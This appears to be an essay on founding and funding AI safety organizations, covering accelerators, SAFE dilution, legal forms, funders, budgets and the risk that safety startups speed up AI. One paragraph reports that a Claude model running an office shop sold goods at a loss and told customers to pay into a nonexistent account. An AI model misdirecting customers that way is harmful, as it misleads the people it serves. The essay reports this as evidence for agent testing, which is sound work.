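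The closest thing to a successor was a 12-hour hackathon that two interns organized in 2025. Prince and Josh, in *hacking away at p doom*, say they started without the firm's explicit permission and that BlueDot Impact provided most of the money. More than 160 people registered for about 30 places, and a dozen teams took part. Entrepreneurs First's *AI Security Hackathon* required projects to contribute to AI safety or security and to be "venture scalable", meaning they could grow large enough to interest venture capitalists. The organizers planned another hackathon for that November. These events suggest that researchers were interested in founding companies, but a one-day hackathon is too short to test whether a company would work.

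### 5050 AI and Y Combinator

Fifty Years' 5050 AI requires much less commitment. The course takes three to four hours a week for 13 weeks, or 39 to 52 hours in total, which is about one full-time week at Entrepreneurs First. It suits a researcher who is unsure about founding a company and doesn't want to quit a job to find out. Fifty Years takes no shares, but as a venture capital firm it probably benefits by meeting promising founders before other investors do.

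Participants who decide to go ahead still need money, and they can seek it from a general accelerator, the best known of which is Y Combinator. Andon Labs, which tests AI agents by having them run small businesses, went through Y Combinator in early 2024 and later joined a safety accelerator. Y Combinator has also influenced the dedicated safety programs, which use its SAFE contract and bring in its former president, Geoff Ralston, as a speaker and investor. But Y Combinator picks companies mainly for their potential to grow, so a safety company competes with every other kind of software startup.

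General accelerators now back companies that build AI safeguards, without a special track for them. *Meet our Winter ’26 Accelerator Cohort* (Grife, 2026) introduced 16 companies that joined the accelerator Startmate. Some build guardrails that stop AI agents from acting on bad information, and others help regulated industries use AI without breaking the law. The rest work on unrelated problems, such as getting hardware into space faster and property developments approved sooner.

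A dedicated accelerator therefore adds little by funding a product that Startmate or Y Combinator would also have funded. It can do more for founders who need help choosing a safety problem, an introduction to an AI company, or investors who won't push them to abandon the mission.

### Seldon Labs

Esben Kran and Finn Metz started Seldon Labs in early 2025. Kran had co-founded Apart Research, which runs AI safety hackathons, and Metz had worked in venture capital and private equity. BlueDot Impact's *Inside Seldon Lab* lists export controls, hardware and resilience among the areas where Seldon wants startups. It also predicts, without giving evidence, that security for highly advanced AI will become the second largest industry in history.

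Seldon's first batch included Andon Labs, Lucid Computing and Workshop Labs. Lucid Computing works on verifying where AI chips are, which could help governments enforce export controls. Workshop Labs builds personal AI that is meant to keep people economically useful instead of replacing them. Seldon planned to take five to ten teams in its second batch and took six. For their demo day on April 16, 2026, it named four of them: 0labs, WeaveMind, Gutenberg and Luthien. It said the batch was working on automated cyber defense for critical infrastructure, AI control, and cheaper ways to monitor AI systems.

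Seldon invests in each company at the start of the program, but its public funding request doesn't give the amount or the share it takes. Applicants would need to ask for both to compare it with other programs. Seldon was also selling a stake in itself through Manifund, so a donor could own part of a for-profit accelerator. Over the previous year, it had received $53,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, along with private investment and donated goods or services.

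Seldon says its first batch raised more than $10 million, but hasn't broken that down by company. The direct investment Kran credits to Seldon is less than 6% of that total. But Kran also credits Seldon with the success of Workshop Labs' funding round, and says Workshop Labs reported this independently. If that round was large, Seldon could deserve credit for much more than 6% of the total.

Seldon also says its companies closed contracts with xAI and Anthropic, and later that they "sold to" both. It gives no contract values, so the sales could be anything from a short trial to a major part of a company's income. Longterm Wiki's detailed profile of Seldon relies heavily on Seldon's own account of its achievements.

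Some of Seldon's help doesn't appear in funding totals. Kran told a commenter on Manifund that Seldon had helped companies become public benefit corporations, hire staff, and adopt business models more likely to support their mission. It had also blocked an investor who Kran guessed might have had a 40% chance of destroying one company's mission within two years. Nobody can check that figure, but keeping out a bad investor may help a safety company more than a somewhat larger funding round. Kran said Seldon had less influence on the companies' direction because the founders had strong opinions of their own.

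Seldon Labs lists three ways its second batch could fail. Strong founders might join AI companies instead, the staff might have too little time for each team, or some companies might drift away from the most important safety problems. It says that in the last case funders would still get competent teams building related tools, but with less impact. That seems too optimistic, because a company that drifts far enough can make AI more capable.

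### Surplus

Surplus is a program for founders who want to build software for the public good. Manifund runs it with Mox, a shared workspace in San Francisco. The final announcement, *Surplus for massive public good*, schedules the program from July 27 to October 16, 2026, with two weeks for developing ideas and finding co-founders and ten weeks of mentoring. It replaced the plans on an older preview page, which named Lightcone Infrastructure as the partner, split the program between Berkeley and San Francisco, and listed a September 18 demo day under a 2025 heading.

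The announcement is open to other proposals but describes three categories:

- *AI for epistemics and coordination* covers tools that help people reason and work together, such as automated fact-checking, forecasting and help with resolving disputes.
- *Public-facing websites* explain important ideas to more people. Examples include AI 2027, an online scenario of rapid AI progress, as well as data visualizations, courses and games.
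- *Community infrastructure* includes job boards, funding platforms and forums for people who work on AI safety and related causes.

These categories are broader than AI security. Fact-checking tools fit Clifford's question about how to preserve a shared sense of reality, but a better job board is defensive only in that it helps other people's safety work.

Habryka of Lightcone has doubts about encouraging young founders, but he called himself "tentatively excited" about the program when he discussed it with its organizer, Austin Chen, in *Podcast Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*.

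By early July, Chen had interviewed 20 founders and begun sending acceptances, according to *Find funding fast*. Surplus had also moved its application deadline from June 24 to July 10. Surplus doesn't appear to have published a list of its companies or any results from the demo day yet.

Surplus may offer founders whose companies close an unusual fallback, a job in the field. According to its preview page, the program is a "fantastic work test", and Manifund, Lightcone and others would be excited to hire people with a founder's skills, though this may no longer hold.

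### What a SAFE costs the founders

Surplus's $100,000 SAFE converts into 5% of a company if the next round values it above the $2 million cap. Suppose two founders own the company equally and later sell 20% of it to new investors. Everyone who already has a stake keeps 80% of it, so the founders' combined share falls from 95% to

95% × 0.8 = 76%,

or 38% each. Surplus's share falls from 5% to 4%.

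Many startups sign a second SAFE before that round. If the founders raise another $500,000 at a $5 million post-money cap, they give up a further 10%. The post-money terms keep the second SAFE from diluting Surplus's stake, so the whole 10% comes out of the founders' shares.

| | Each founder | Surplus | Second SAFE investor | New investors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surplus's SAFE only, before the round | 47.5% | 5% | – | – |
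| Surplus's SAFE only, after the round | 38% | 4% | – | 20% |
| Both SAFEs, before the round | 42.5% | 5% | 10% | – |
| Both SAFEs, after the round | 34% | 4% | 8% | 20% |

New investors may also ask the company to set aside shares for future staff. If it reserves 10% after the round, each founder in the simpler case ends up with about 33% instead of 38%.

A smaller share can still be worth more. If the new investors pay $2 million for their 20%, the company is worth $10 million on paper. Each founder's 38% is then worth $3.8 million and Surplus's 4% is worth $400,000, although nobody can spend that money until the company is sold or its shares are traded.

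Accelerators look for companies that could become large because of the same arithmetic. An accelerator that invests $100,000 in each of ten companies has spent $1 million. If nine fail and it owns 4% of the tenth, that company has to sell for $25 million for the accelerator to recover its $1 million. Further funding rounds would dilute the 4% and raise the required price. An accelerator with philanthropic backers can accept a loss, but one that needs to attract ordinary investors can't do so for long.

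### Whether customers provide useful feedback

Surplus argues that companies have "tight feedback loops", because a customer who keeps paying shows that the product is worth more to them than it costs. It adds that companies can draw on much more capital and attract good staff by offering shares.

Prince and Josh make a related argument with the formula "impact = magnitude × direction". They think people in AI safety concentrate on direction, meaning whether their work helps at all, and neglect how much it could help. Startups can grow quickly because their funding doesn't depend on donors' generosity. But by the same formula, a company a hundred times as large as a charity may do more harm than the charity does good, even if the company's direction is only slightly negative. Prince and Josh admit that staying on course is "tough". They cite companies such as Goodfire and Andon Labs as evidence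 that it can be done, but these examples only show that people can start and fund safety companies.

The main objection is that customers pay to prevent their own losses, while a catastrophe mostly harms other people. Suppose a safeguard lowers the yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster by 1 in 10,000, which makes it worth $100 million a year to society. The owners of a $10 billion company can lose no more than $10 billion, so the safeguard is worth at most $1 million a year to them. A startup that listens carefully to such a customer will therefore put too little effort into preventing the disaster. It will get better feedback on fraud, data leaks and other common problems, and its investors will encourage it to work on those.

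Laws can narrow the gap by requiring safeguards, and insurers can do so by charging less to companies that have them. Neither closes it completely, because insurers also limit how much they will pay out.

A further weakness in Surplus's version of the argument is that donors still decide which problems get money. Surplus expects many sales to come from nonprofits that spend donations from Anthropic employees or the OpenAI Foundation. Unlike most grantmakers, these nonprofits will know whether they like using a product, but they can buy only what their donors allow.

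Sequoia, Khosla and Coatue put $60 million into the seed round of Corma, a company building AI for cyber defense (Constantin, *Corma raised $60M from Sequoia to build the defensive AI*, 2026). This is 40 times the $1.5 million that Surplus raised for its whole first batch. Cyber defense is valuable, but accelerators have little reason to subsidize the parts that large investors are competing to fund.

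Sequent, a London startup, has a smaller round and a more safety-minded investor, Jaan Tallinn. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic's Series A lead investor, Jaan Tallinn, backs Sequent*, reports that it raised $2.2 million for a tool that searches for mathematical proofs that software obeys its safety rules. The tool could eventually help secure critical systems, but Tech.eu's *Anthropic backer Jaan Tallinn backs Sequent* (2026) reports that the company will start with blockchain smart contracts, programs that move digital money automatically. This is a sensible first market, because a single bug can quickly cost the owner a lot of money. But Sequent will learn from its first customers what cryptocurrency firms need, which may differ from what power grid operators or AI companies need.

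Two companies from Seldon's portfolio show how both arguments work in practice.

Andon Labs is the better case for market feedback. In 2025 it helped Anthropic test whether a Claude model could run a small shop in the company's office. Claude sold some goods at a loss and told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. A test like this reveals mistakes that a short exam would miss, because some appear only after an agent has worked for days or weeks. If AI companies keep buying such tests, they are probably learning from them.

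The developers that buy Andon Labs' test may, however, be learning how to make their agents better at business. A developer can use the same test to find out that an agent is unreliable and what to fix before selling a more capable one. Even a developer that cared nothing about safety might buy it, so sales show that the test is informative but not that it reduces catastrophic risk. Andon Labs also has a commercial reason to avoid embarrassing its customers, but this is less of a concern because it publishes many of its results.

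Luthien's AI control software had a much less obvious market. Luthien had become a for-profit partly to join Seldon's second batch, and its founders were due to pitch at the April demo day. It ended months later.

Lack of customers may not have been the reason, so Luthien's case doesn't prove that the market neglects AI control. It does fit the objection, since most businesses have more immediate worries than an AI system that deliberately works against them. It also fits Surplus's argument. If customers didn't want the product, the founders found out within months and could move on, whereas small grants might have kept them going for years. But customers can be wrong about a danger that hasn't hurt them yet, and a founder who judges the work only by their interest may give up on something useful.

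Although customers can tell whether a product works, they are poor judges of whether it prevents a catastrophe. Their feedback is most useful when the same failure would cause both an ordinary loss and a disaster. For example, when an AI model is stolen, the developer loses something very expensive and the thief gets a system that may be dangerous. A company like TamperSec can learn from data centers whether its enclosures stop intruders, but not whether the enclosures would help countries check each other's compliance with an AI treaty, because no government is yet buying them for that purpose.

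An accelerator can use this to test applicants by asking who loses money today from the failure their product prevents, and whether a larger version of that failure would be a catastrophe. If it wouldn't be, the company may be a good investment, but it doesn't need money meant for safety. If it would be, but nobody is losing money yet, the founders need a different kind of buyer. Surplus suggests prizes, payments for past results, and "advance market commitments", in which a funder promises to buy a product that doesn't exist yet. For example, a funder that wanted better AI control could promise to pay for the first tool that passed a difficult test by independent experts. The founders would then get quick feedback on the risk itself.

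## Choosing a legal form and raising the first money

A new team's legal form should depend on who will be paying for its work in a few years. A team funded by customers usually needs a company, and one funded by donors usually needs a charity. Many teams don't yet know who their funders will be when they raise their first money, and some choices of legal form are expensive to undo.

### Legal forms

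A team can postpone choosing a legal form by signing an agreement with a fiscal sponsor, which lets it take donations immediately. Ashgro, one such sponsor, received six of the 2026 grants listed by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, on behalf of projects such as AI Safety Camp. Sponsored projects can be large. Poseidon Research, for example, got $675,000 through the Center for New Data. In return, the sponsor takes a share of the project's income and has legal control of the money. It may also employ the staff and own what they produce.

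Founders can incorporate an American charity in days, but they must then apply to the IRS for tax-exempt status, which can take six months or more. A shorter, faster application is open only to groups that expect to receive no more than $50,000 a year, which rules out almost any team with salaries. Approval is normally retroactive to the date of incorporation if the charity applied within 27 months of that date. This helps donors with their taxes, but some funders won't wait for approval. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, for example, requires a nonprofit to have charity status or a fiscal sponsor when it applies for a grant.

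A company is quick to form and can sell shares. A public benefit corporation costs about the same, and its public purpose matters to some donors. Coefficient Giving, for example, will consider funding one but doesn't expect to fund other for-profits. The Survival and Flourishing Fund supports companies in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia with either grants or investments. TamperSec, the hardware company from Catalyze's pilot, received $598,000 in the fund's 2026 round.

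Some teams combine a charity that does research with a company that sells products. The charity can then raise money from donors and the company from investors, but the two need separate accounts and must charge each other fair prices.

The times and costs below are rough figures for the United States.

| Form | Set-up | Typical cost | Who can fund it | Hard to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal sponsorship | Days to weeks | 5–10% of income | Donors and foundations | The sponsor has to agree to any transfer of money or research |
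| Own charity | Days to incorporate, often six months or more for tax status | $600 IRS fee, plus legal help and yearly accounts | Donors and foundations | Assets must stay in charitable use |
| Company | Days | A few hundred to a few thousand dollars | Investors, customers, a few philanthropic funders | Investors keep their shares and rights |
| Public benefit corporation | Days | About the same | The same, plus Coefficient Giving in some cases | The same |
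| Charity and company | Months | Both sets of costs, plus contracts between them | All of the above | Who owns the research |

Changing from a charity to a company is the hardest switch, because the company has to pay fair value for anything the charity built with donations. Changing from a company to a charity requires investors to sell or give up their shares. A sponsor is the best default for a research or field-building team that is still unsure which form to choose. But if the team might later form a company, it and the sponsor should agree on who will own its code before that code has any value.

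### Where first money comes from

Coefficient Giving makes the largest first grants. Project Tailwind, its open call for founders, offers "pre-seed" grants of $200,000 to $2 million, which pay for 9 to 18 months of developing an idea and building a team. Its seed grants are $2 million to $20 million for 18 to 36 months. Founders can get a pre-seed grant before they have a legal entity. Promising applicants submit a proposal and then pitch to staff in a short meeting. Coefficient Giving aims to decide quickly after the pitch, but it doesn't give a number of days or promise to answer everyone.

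Coefficient Giving's ordinary process is slower. It says a typical investigation takes one to three months and about 20 hours of the applicant's time, while complex or multi-year grants usually take four to six months. Applicants may first go through two rounds of screening. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January 2026, allowed three weeks for a short expression of interest and another three for the full proposal. Even a typical grant could therefore take about four and a half months. Staff can move much faster. They approved $10 million for an institute to bring top mathematicians into AI safety 12 days after first talking to its founder, Jacob Tsimerman, but he is a Fields Medalist, so his case may not be typical.

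The Survival and Flourishing Fund asks several "recommenders" to evaluate applications, and the investor Jaan Tallinn provides much of the money. Its main round for 2026 closed in April, with results due in September. Applicants almost always have to win a smaller "Speculation Grant" first, from one of a group of people whom Tallinn or the fund's advisers trust. Most hear back within a month. The fund says a charity then typically waits about 20 business days for the money, but checks can add one to three months. The recommenders change every round, so teams can't count on a renewal but can reasonably reapply after a rejection.

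Manifund gives individuals, called regrantors, budgets to grant at their own discretion, and they can approve a public proposal within days. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, an August 2026 digest, puts Manifund's giving in 2025 at $6 million across 234 grants, an average of about $26,000. Four regrantors gave the research group Timaeus its first $143,000 in August 2023. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026 now more than ever* says Timaeus later merged with Resolution, which won $160 million from Coefficient Giving. Manifund chose this example as a success. Coefficient Giving describes Resolution as a new organization led by Geoffrey Irving, so Timaeus deserves only part of the credit for the $160 million.

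Lightcone Commons, a new platform from Lightcone Infrastructure, helps several funders share the cost of a grant. It plans four rounds a year, and it scheduled the first round's recommendations for two months after the deadline. But its funders don't commit money in advance, so founders don't know how much the next round will have.

Other funders run calls on narrow subjects. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* offered $100,000 to $2 million for work on how countries other than the United States and China can make AI safer, with a final decision within eight weeks. Schmidt Sciences' *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)* offered either up to $1 million or $1 million to $5 million and above for technical projects lasting one to three years. These calls suit teams whose plans already fit the subject, because a team that changes its plan to fit may do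 the funder's project badly.

Only companies can raise money from specialist venture funds. *Funding*, a directory of AI safety funders, listed the Safe AI Fund, Juniper Ventures and Tallinn's Metaplanet as open to applications in March 2026. The Safe AI Fund initially invests $100,000, and early investments like this usually take the form of a SAFE (simple agreement for future equity). Venture funds don't usually have application rounds or deadlines, so a decision may take months, or only days if the investor fears losing the deal.

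In the same month, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency was accepting applications, but the country's AI Security Institute was not. Both mainly fund research, not starting organizations. Government funders also often pay in arrears, which is hard for a team with no savings, so their grants usually work better as a second source of money.

| Source | Size of grant or investment | Time to a decision |
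|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, pre-seed | $200,000–2 million | "Rapid" after the pitch; ordinary investigations take 1–3 months |
| Coefficient Giving, seed | $2–20 million | The same |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, yearly round | $4,000 to about $3.2 million in 2026, including established groups | 6–8 months from the round's announcement |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, Speculation Grant | Varies | Usually a few weeks to a month |
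| Manifund regrantors | About $26,000 on average in 2025 | Can be days |
| Astralis Foundation's 2026 call | $100,000–2 million | Up to 8 weeks |
| Safe AI Fund | $100,000 at first | Varies |

### Whether the 2026 boom favors new organizations

Money was much tighter in 2023. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founders had been major donors to AI safety, had collapsed in November 2022, and some grantees never received what its fund had promised. Open Philanthropy was holding new organizations to a higher standard, and another funder, Lightspeed Grants, gave away $8 million in 2023 and then went inactive. In August 2026, *Tech IPOs could deliver tens of billions to effective-altruist philanthropy* (Dina, 2026) described the effective altruism movement as still recovering.

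Coefficient Giving now gives several times as much. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to exceed $1 billion in 2026. It also says that part of its job is to help create missing organizations. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, rather than from AI company staff.

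The sums from Anthropic and OpenAI are much larger, but most are still promises.

| Source | Commitment | Known progress |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's public benefit fund | 5% of the company's shares | Announced October 2026 |
| Anthropic's seven co-founders | 80% of their equity | No public total for AI safety |
| Anthropic's employees | Early hires could get their donations matched 3 to 1 | About half of staff take part in matching; no public total for AI safety |
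| OpenAI Foundation | $1 billion in 2026, across all causes | $130 million in grants by August |

Little of this is reserved for independent safety organizations. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, reports that Anthropic will keep much of its safety research in-house and has suggested using the new fund to address AI's effects on jobs. The OpenAI Foundation announced another $50 million in October, but it went to 163 community groups working on things like local journalism and access to services (OpenAI Foundation, *Supporting Communities*, 2026). The bulletin's guess is that the foundation will spend about $250 million on AI safety this year, after nothing in 2025.

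Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. Stan (2026) notes in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that this projection depends on both Anthropic and OpenAI going public. Anthropic did so on November 19 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*. Companies usually bar employees from selling shares for up to six months after a listing. If Anthropic's terms are typical, its employees will find it hard to give away much of their wealth until about May 2027.

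Anthropic and its founders have promised shares, so the value of their promises depends on the share price. The company's 5% pledge was worth $75 billion at the listing price, and would have been worth $100 billion at the $2 trillion valuation that Olson used as an example. If the company then lost 80% of its listing value, the pledge would be worth $15 billion, about 15 times what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety this year.

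A crash would do more damage through the donors who are paying for safety work now. Chen (2026) suspects in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* that Tallinn and Moskovitz are heavily invested in AI too, so a founder with grants from both may be less protected than it seems. One commenter on Chen's questions put the chance of an 80% fall within two years at 10% or more. Another thought it might not matter much, because a crash would probably mean slower AI progress and make safety funding less urgent. That may be right for the field as a whole, but a new organization would still have to pay salaries.

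The boom clearly benefits some new organizations. Coefficient Giving gave Resolution its largest AI safety grant and is looking for founders among the staff of AI companies. It is less clear whether unknown founders benefit. Grantmakers are already short of time, and *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* reports that dozens of philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions of dollars in the next several years. A grantmaker can move far more money by assessing one $20 million proposal than a hundred $50,000 ones.

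EA Funds points out that large grants to established organizations depend on earlier, smaller grants that got those organizations started. Manifund and BlueDot Impact, which both make small grants, expect to give about $10 million between them in 2026, or 1% of Coefficient Giving's expected total. A donor who wants more new organizations could therefore make a large difference by giving to funds that make small first grants.

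### A first-year budget

Suppose three people start a research organization under a fiscal sponsor that charges 10%. They pay themselves $120,000 each, which is modest for technical staff in San Francisco.

| Item | First year |
|---|---|
| Three salaries | $360,000 |
| Payroll taxes and benefits, at 20% | $72,000 |
| Computing | $60,000 |
| Desks, at $500 per person per month | $18,000 |
| Travel | $12,000 |
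| Legal help, accounting, insurance and software | $18,000 |
| 10% reserve for surprises | $54,000 |
| Sponsor's fee, 10% of the money raised | $66,000 |
| Total | $660,000 |

This comes to $55,000 a month. Catalyze's funding network aims to provide $50,000 to $300,000, which would last this team between four weeks and five and a half months.

Computing power is the easiest resource to get donated. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits, but only for research on open-weight models, which anyone can download.

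Overhead may exceed the funder's limit. Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* says the funder usually limits indirect costs to 15% of direct costs for organizations other than universities. If the sponsor's fee, the desks and the legal and accounting line all count as indirect, this budget's indirect costs are $102,000, or 18% of its $558,000 in direct costs. The founders should ask how the funder classifies each item before they settle the budget.

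Suppose the $660,000 arrives on January 1 and the team spends it evenly over the year. If the next funder takes four months to decide, the team has to apply by the end of August to hear back before the money runs out. That leaves no time for the payment to arrive or for the founders to look elsewhere after a refusal. A safer schedule allows one month for payment and keeps two months of cash in reserve.

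| Date | Cash left | Step |
|---|---|---|
| May 1 | $440,000 | Start writing the next application |
| May 31 | $385,000 | Submit it |
| September 30 | $165,000 | Receive the decision |
| October 31 | $110,000 | Receive the money |
| December 31 | $0 | First grant runs out |

The team therefore has to start raising money again after four months and apply after five. A fund with one main round a year can make this harder. If the same team started in June and the Survival and Flourishing Fund kept its 2026 calendar, the team would run out of money the following May, about four months before the main round's results.

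### How much runway to ask for

Funders have good reasons to prefer giving new teams short grants. They know little about how the founders work together, and they can learn more from a few months of results than from a longer proposal. If a team does badly, funders can stop early and fund someone else. Coefficient Giving's governance call offered first grants of one to two years, with a possible renewal once there was more evidence and an early top-up if things went well. Tailwind's founders can apply for seed funding after three months.

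The case for longer grants is strongest for exploratory research. Commenting on Catalyze Impact's plans, Collman called the expectation of a concrete agenda within a few months one of the field's most harmful dynamics, because it pushes people away from neglected problems. Collman argued for two years of guaranteed funding, and the schedule above supports this. With one year of money, the team has five months of work to show when it applies again, compared with 17 months with two years.

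Established groups already get multi-year funding. Coefficient Giving's staff recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research and $68 million over three for Epoch AI. Both groups have the track records to justify it, but new organizations need the time more because they are less likely to know yet what works.

Collman's compromise, which guarantees the founders' income but gives the organization a shorter grant, costs less than it might seem. In this budget, a second year of pay and benefits for all three founders costs $432,000. If the organization continues, its next grant would have to cover those salaries anyway, so the guarantee costs extra only if the organization closes. If half of these organizations closed after a year, the average extra cost would be at most $216,000 per organization, and less if some founders soon found other jobs. The funder would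 have to find a legal way to pay people whose organization no longer exists, perhaps through a fellowship at the fiscal sponsor.

Two years of secure funding is harder to justify for a training program or a product, which can show results within months. It can also keep an unhappy founding team together for too long. A funder can limit this risk by reviewing the work after a year and, if it decides to stop funding, paying for a few more months so the organization can close properly.

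Founders who can't get two years of funding should at least ask for 18 months. That would cost this team $990,000, which is within Tailwind's limits for a pre-seed grant, and the team would next have to apply in the eleventh month instead of the fifth.

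## Preventing new organizations from doing harm

When a new charity fails, it usually wastes its seed grant and its founders' time. A new AI safety organization can do more damage, even through its success. Incubators have most reason to fear a company whose founders start it out of concern about AI, but which grows very large and speeds up the development of dangerous systems.

### Safety founders who speed up AI

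When Kidd praised founders, Habryka asked whether the central examples of founders in AI safety weren't the people who started OpenAI, Anthropic and arguably DeepMind, with Mechanize as the next example. Safety research needs capable models and people who can train them, and both are worth far more to a company that sells AI than to one that only studies its safety. Founders who want to stay at the frontier need a lot of money, so they soon have a safety argument for doing whatever is most profitable.

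OpenAI is the clearest case of a new organization that may have done harm despite its founding aims. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and according to ArcaMax, a news site, Elon Musk gave it tens of millions of dollars expecting it to stay a nonprofit and create safe AI for the public's benefit. He later sued OpenAI. Open Philanthropy also made OpenAI a large early grant. OpenAI later released ChatGPT, which set off a commercial race. Nobody knows how much later that race would have begun without OpenAI, since Google had already published the design behind today's language models.

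Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, is a more disputed case. The essay *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate accelerationists* argues that these researchers did damage twice, first by scaling up OpenAI's GPT models and then by starting a competitor. The essay is openly one-sided and gives almost no weight to Anthropic's technical safety work. Its claim that nothing could make up for the lost time rests on a guess about how fast everyone else would have moved without them.

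On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first, and of using "safety branding" to win over investors, employees and the public. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports the Center's more specific charges that Anthropic pitched self-improvement to investors as a core advantage, dropped its unilateral pause commitments in February, and lobbied to weaken safety bills.

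More than 1,000 people had signed the statement by November 24, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks, who work on the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. The signatories include people who start or fund safety organizations, such as Geoffrey Irving of Resolution and Geoff Ralston of the Safe AI Fund. They also include accelerationists and a co-founder of Anthropic's rival xAI, who probably had different reasons for signing. The Center's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) describes the statement's target as the gap between Anthropic's branding and its conduct. The statement says Anthropic's rivals are racing too, so it doesn't show that the world would be safer without Anthropic.

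In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), MIRI president Nate Soares says AI companies usually defend themselves by claiming that they can't stop AI development but can do it more safely than their competitors. He isn't sure whether that could justify building the technology. But he thinks anyone who does build it must also do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to make this necessary, and that Anthropic hasn't done so.

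Two writers defended Anthropic, at least in part, a few weeks before the statement. *Anthropic are the Good Guys* (Vendrov, 2026) compares its founders to the physicists who watched the first nuclear test and decided it was time to get serious. Vendrov used to work at Anthropic, though, and recalls being paralyzed there by a "fear-greed complex". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with bold stands, some of which required substantial sacrifices, and with a relatively strong but inadequate safety culture. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that a company can be the best of the alternatives and still fall short of what the situation needs.

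Critics and defenders of Anthropic mostly disagree about what its rivals would have done without it, and no available evidence will settle that. But sympathetic accounts describe founders who took the danger seriously, so an incubator can't assume that sincere concern will keep a company out of the race.

Three researchers left Epoch AI, which safety donors fund, and founded Mechanize in 2025 to build training environments that help AI systems learn to do people's jobs. They have said openly that they want to automate the whole economy, so they didn't abandon a safety mission. Still, safety money helped to train people who then used their expertise for something many of the donors oppose. However, a commenter under Kidd's post argued that safety-minded training environments are good on balance, because they can teach models to lie less and take fewer reckless actions.

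Hobbhahn argued in 2023 that an organization with less than about $50 million couldn't train models close to the frontier. Few incubated organizations will ever have that much, so they are more likely to speed up AI by supplying work that other developers use. This usually happens through a capabilities externality, where safety work unintentionally helps make AI systems more powerful. Hobbhahn's examples were agents built for evaluations and new findings in interpretability.

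A program can also do harm without launching an organization. One person who helped MIRI recruit at workshops between 2018 and 2020 said the most obvious result of their conversations with participants was that one quit an unrelated job to make OpenAI's models more capable. The recruiter still guessed that the workshops did more good than harm, but warned that the people running brief, persuasive programs know very little about those whose careers they change. The people who are easiest to persuade quickly may also be the most confused about strategy.

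### Other ways founders make things worse

A bad first attempt can spoil an area for later ones, because funders and officials remember it. Hobbhahn guessed that this had happened to AI safety funding by 2023. Open Philanthropy had seen what became of OpenAI and had watched Redwood Research grow quickly and then shrink. This may have made funders more cautious, and potential founders may have noticed and held back. The collapse of FTX could also explain much of that caution. But Hobbhahn considered Redwood mostly a success, so even a reasonable bet can put funders off.

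New organizations also take people away from more useful work. Employees can leave for a large AI company, but a founder who leaves may have to close the organization and lay off friends. The people who run incubators could also work elsewhere, and one founder of the Longtermist Entrepreneurship Project left it for a job that looked more useful.

Some weak organizations survive because they are good at pleasing funders. They are hard to identify from outside, since pleasing funders produces the same grants and endorsements as doing good work. The three organizations that Jade Leung advised in 2020, for example, rated the help as very useful, although Leung doubted that it had changed much. An adviser who needed another grant could have cited those ratings in the application.

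The last danger is fast growth, which leaves fewer experienced people to teach each newcomer how the field reasons. A commenter on Kidd's post compared this to "Eternal September". Usenet, an early internet discussion network, absorbed a batch of new students each September until commercial services began bringing in newcomers all year and the old norms broke down.

If a field grows by a factor of *g* in a year and nobody leaves, newcomers make up (*g* − 1)/*g* of it at the end of the year. At Kidd's figure of 1.25x a year, newcomers would be 20% of the field. At Hobbhahn's goal of tenfold growth every two years, or about 3.2x a year, they would be 68%, so most people would have less than a year's experience.

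MATS may already show some of this. A participant in its eighth program met some people who seemed never to have thought much about whether AI might threaten human survival, though most were concerned about it. Another commenter suggested an innocent explanation: people who had cared about the problem for years applied to the early programs, leaving fewer for the later ones. Incubators recruit heavily from MATS, but they can't rely on it to have taught founders the strategic arguments.

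### The unilateralist's curse

A harmful project sometimes goes ahead because many people could start it and only one of them has to think it's a good idea. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this the unilateralist's curse. It can happen even when no one is selfish or careless.

Suppose an incubator suggests the same idea to five founders: a free tool that strips the safeguards out of AI models, so that researchers can study what is left. Suppose also that the tool would do more harm than good, that each founder has a 10% chance of misjudging it as good, and that they all decide independently. The chance that at least one of them builds it is

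1 − 0.9⁵ = 41%.

If each of *N* people independently has a chance *p* of making the mistake, the chance that someone acts on it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. With 20 founders and *p* = 10%, that chance is 88%.

Their earlier working paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013), gives a real example. Many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia in the mid-19th century. In 1859 the landowner Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two, reportedly because he thought they would do little harm and provide "a touch of home". They multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

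Incubators can strengthen the curse by showing an idea to more people and by teaching founders to ignore discouragement. Funders are subject to it too. If four funders reject a project as dangerous and a fifth doesn't know about the rejections, the founder needs to persuade only the fifth. Funders can reduce this risk by telling each other when they have declined a project because of possible harm rather than poor quality.

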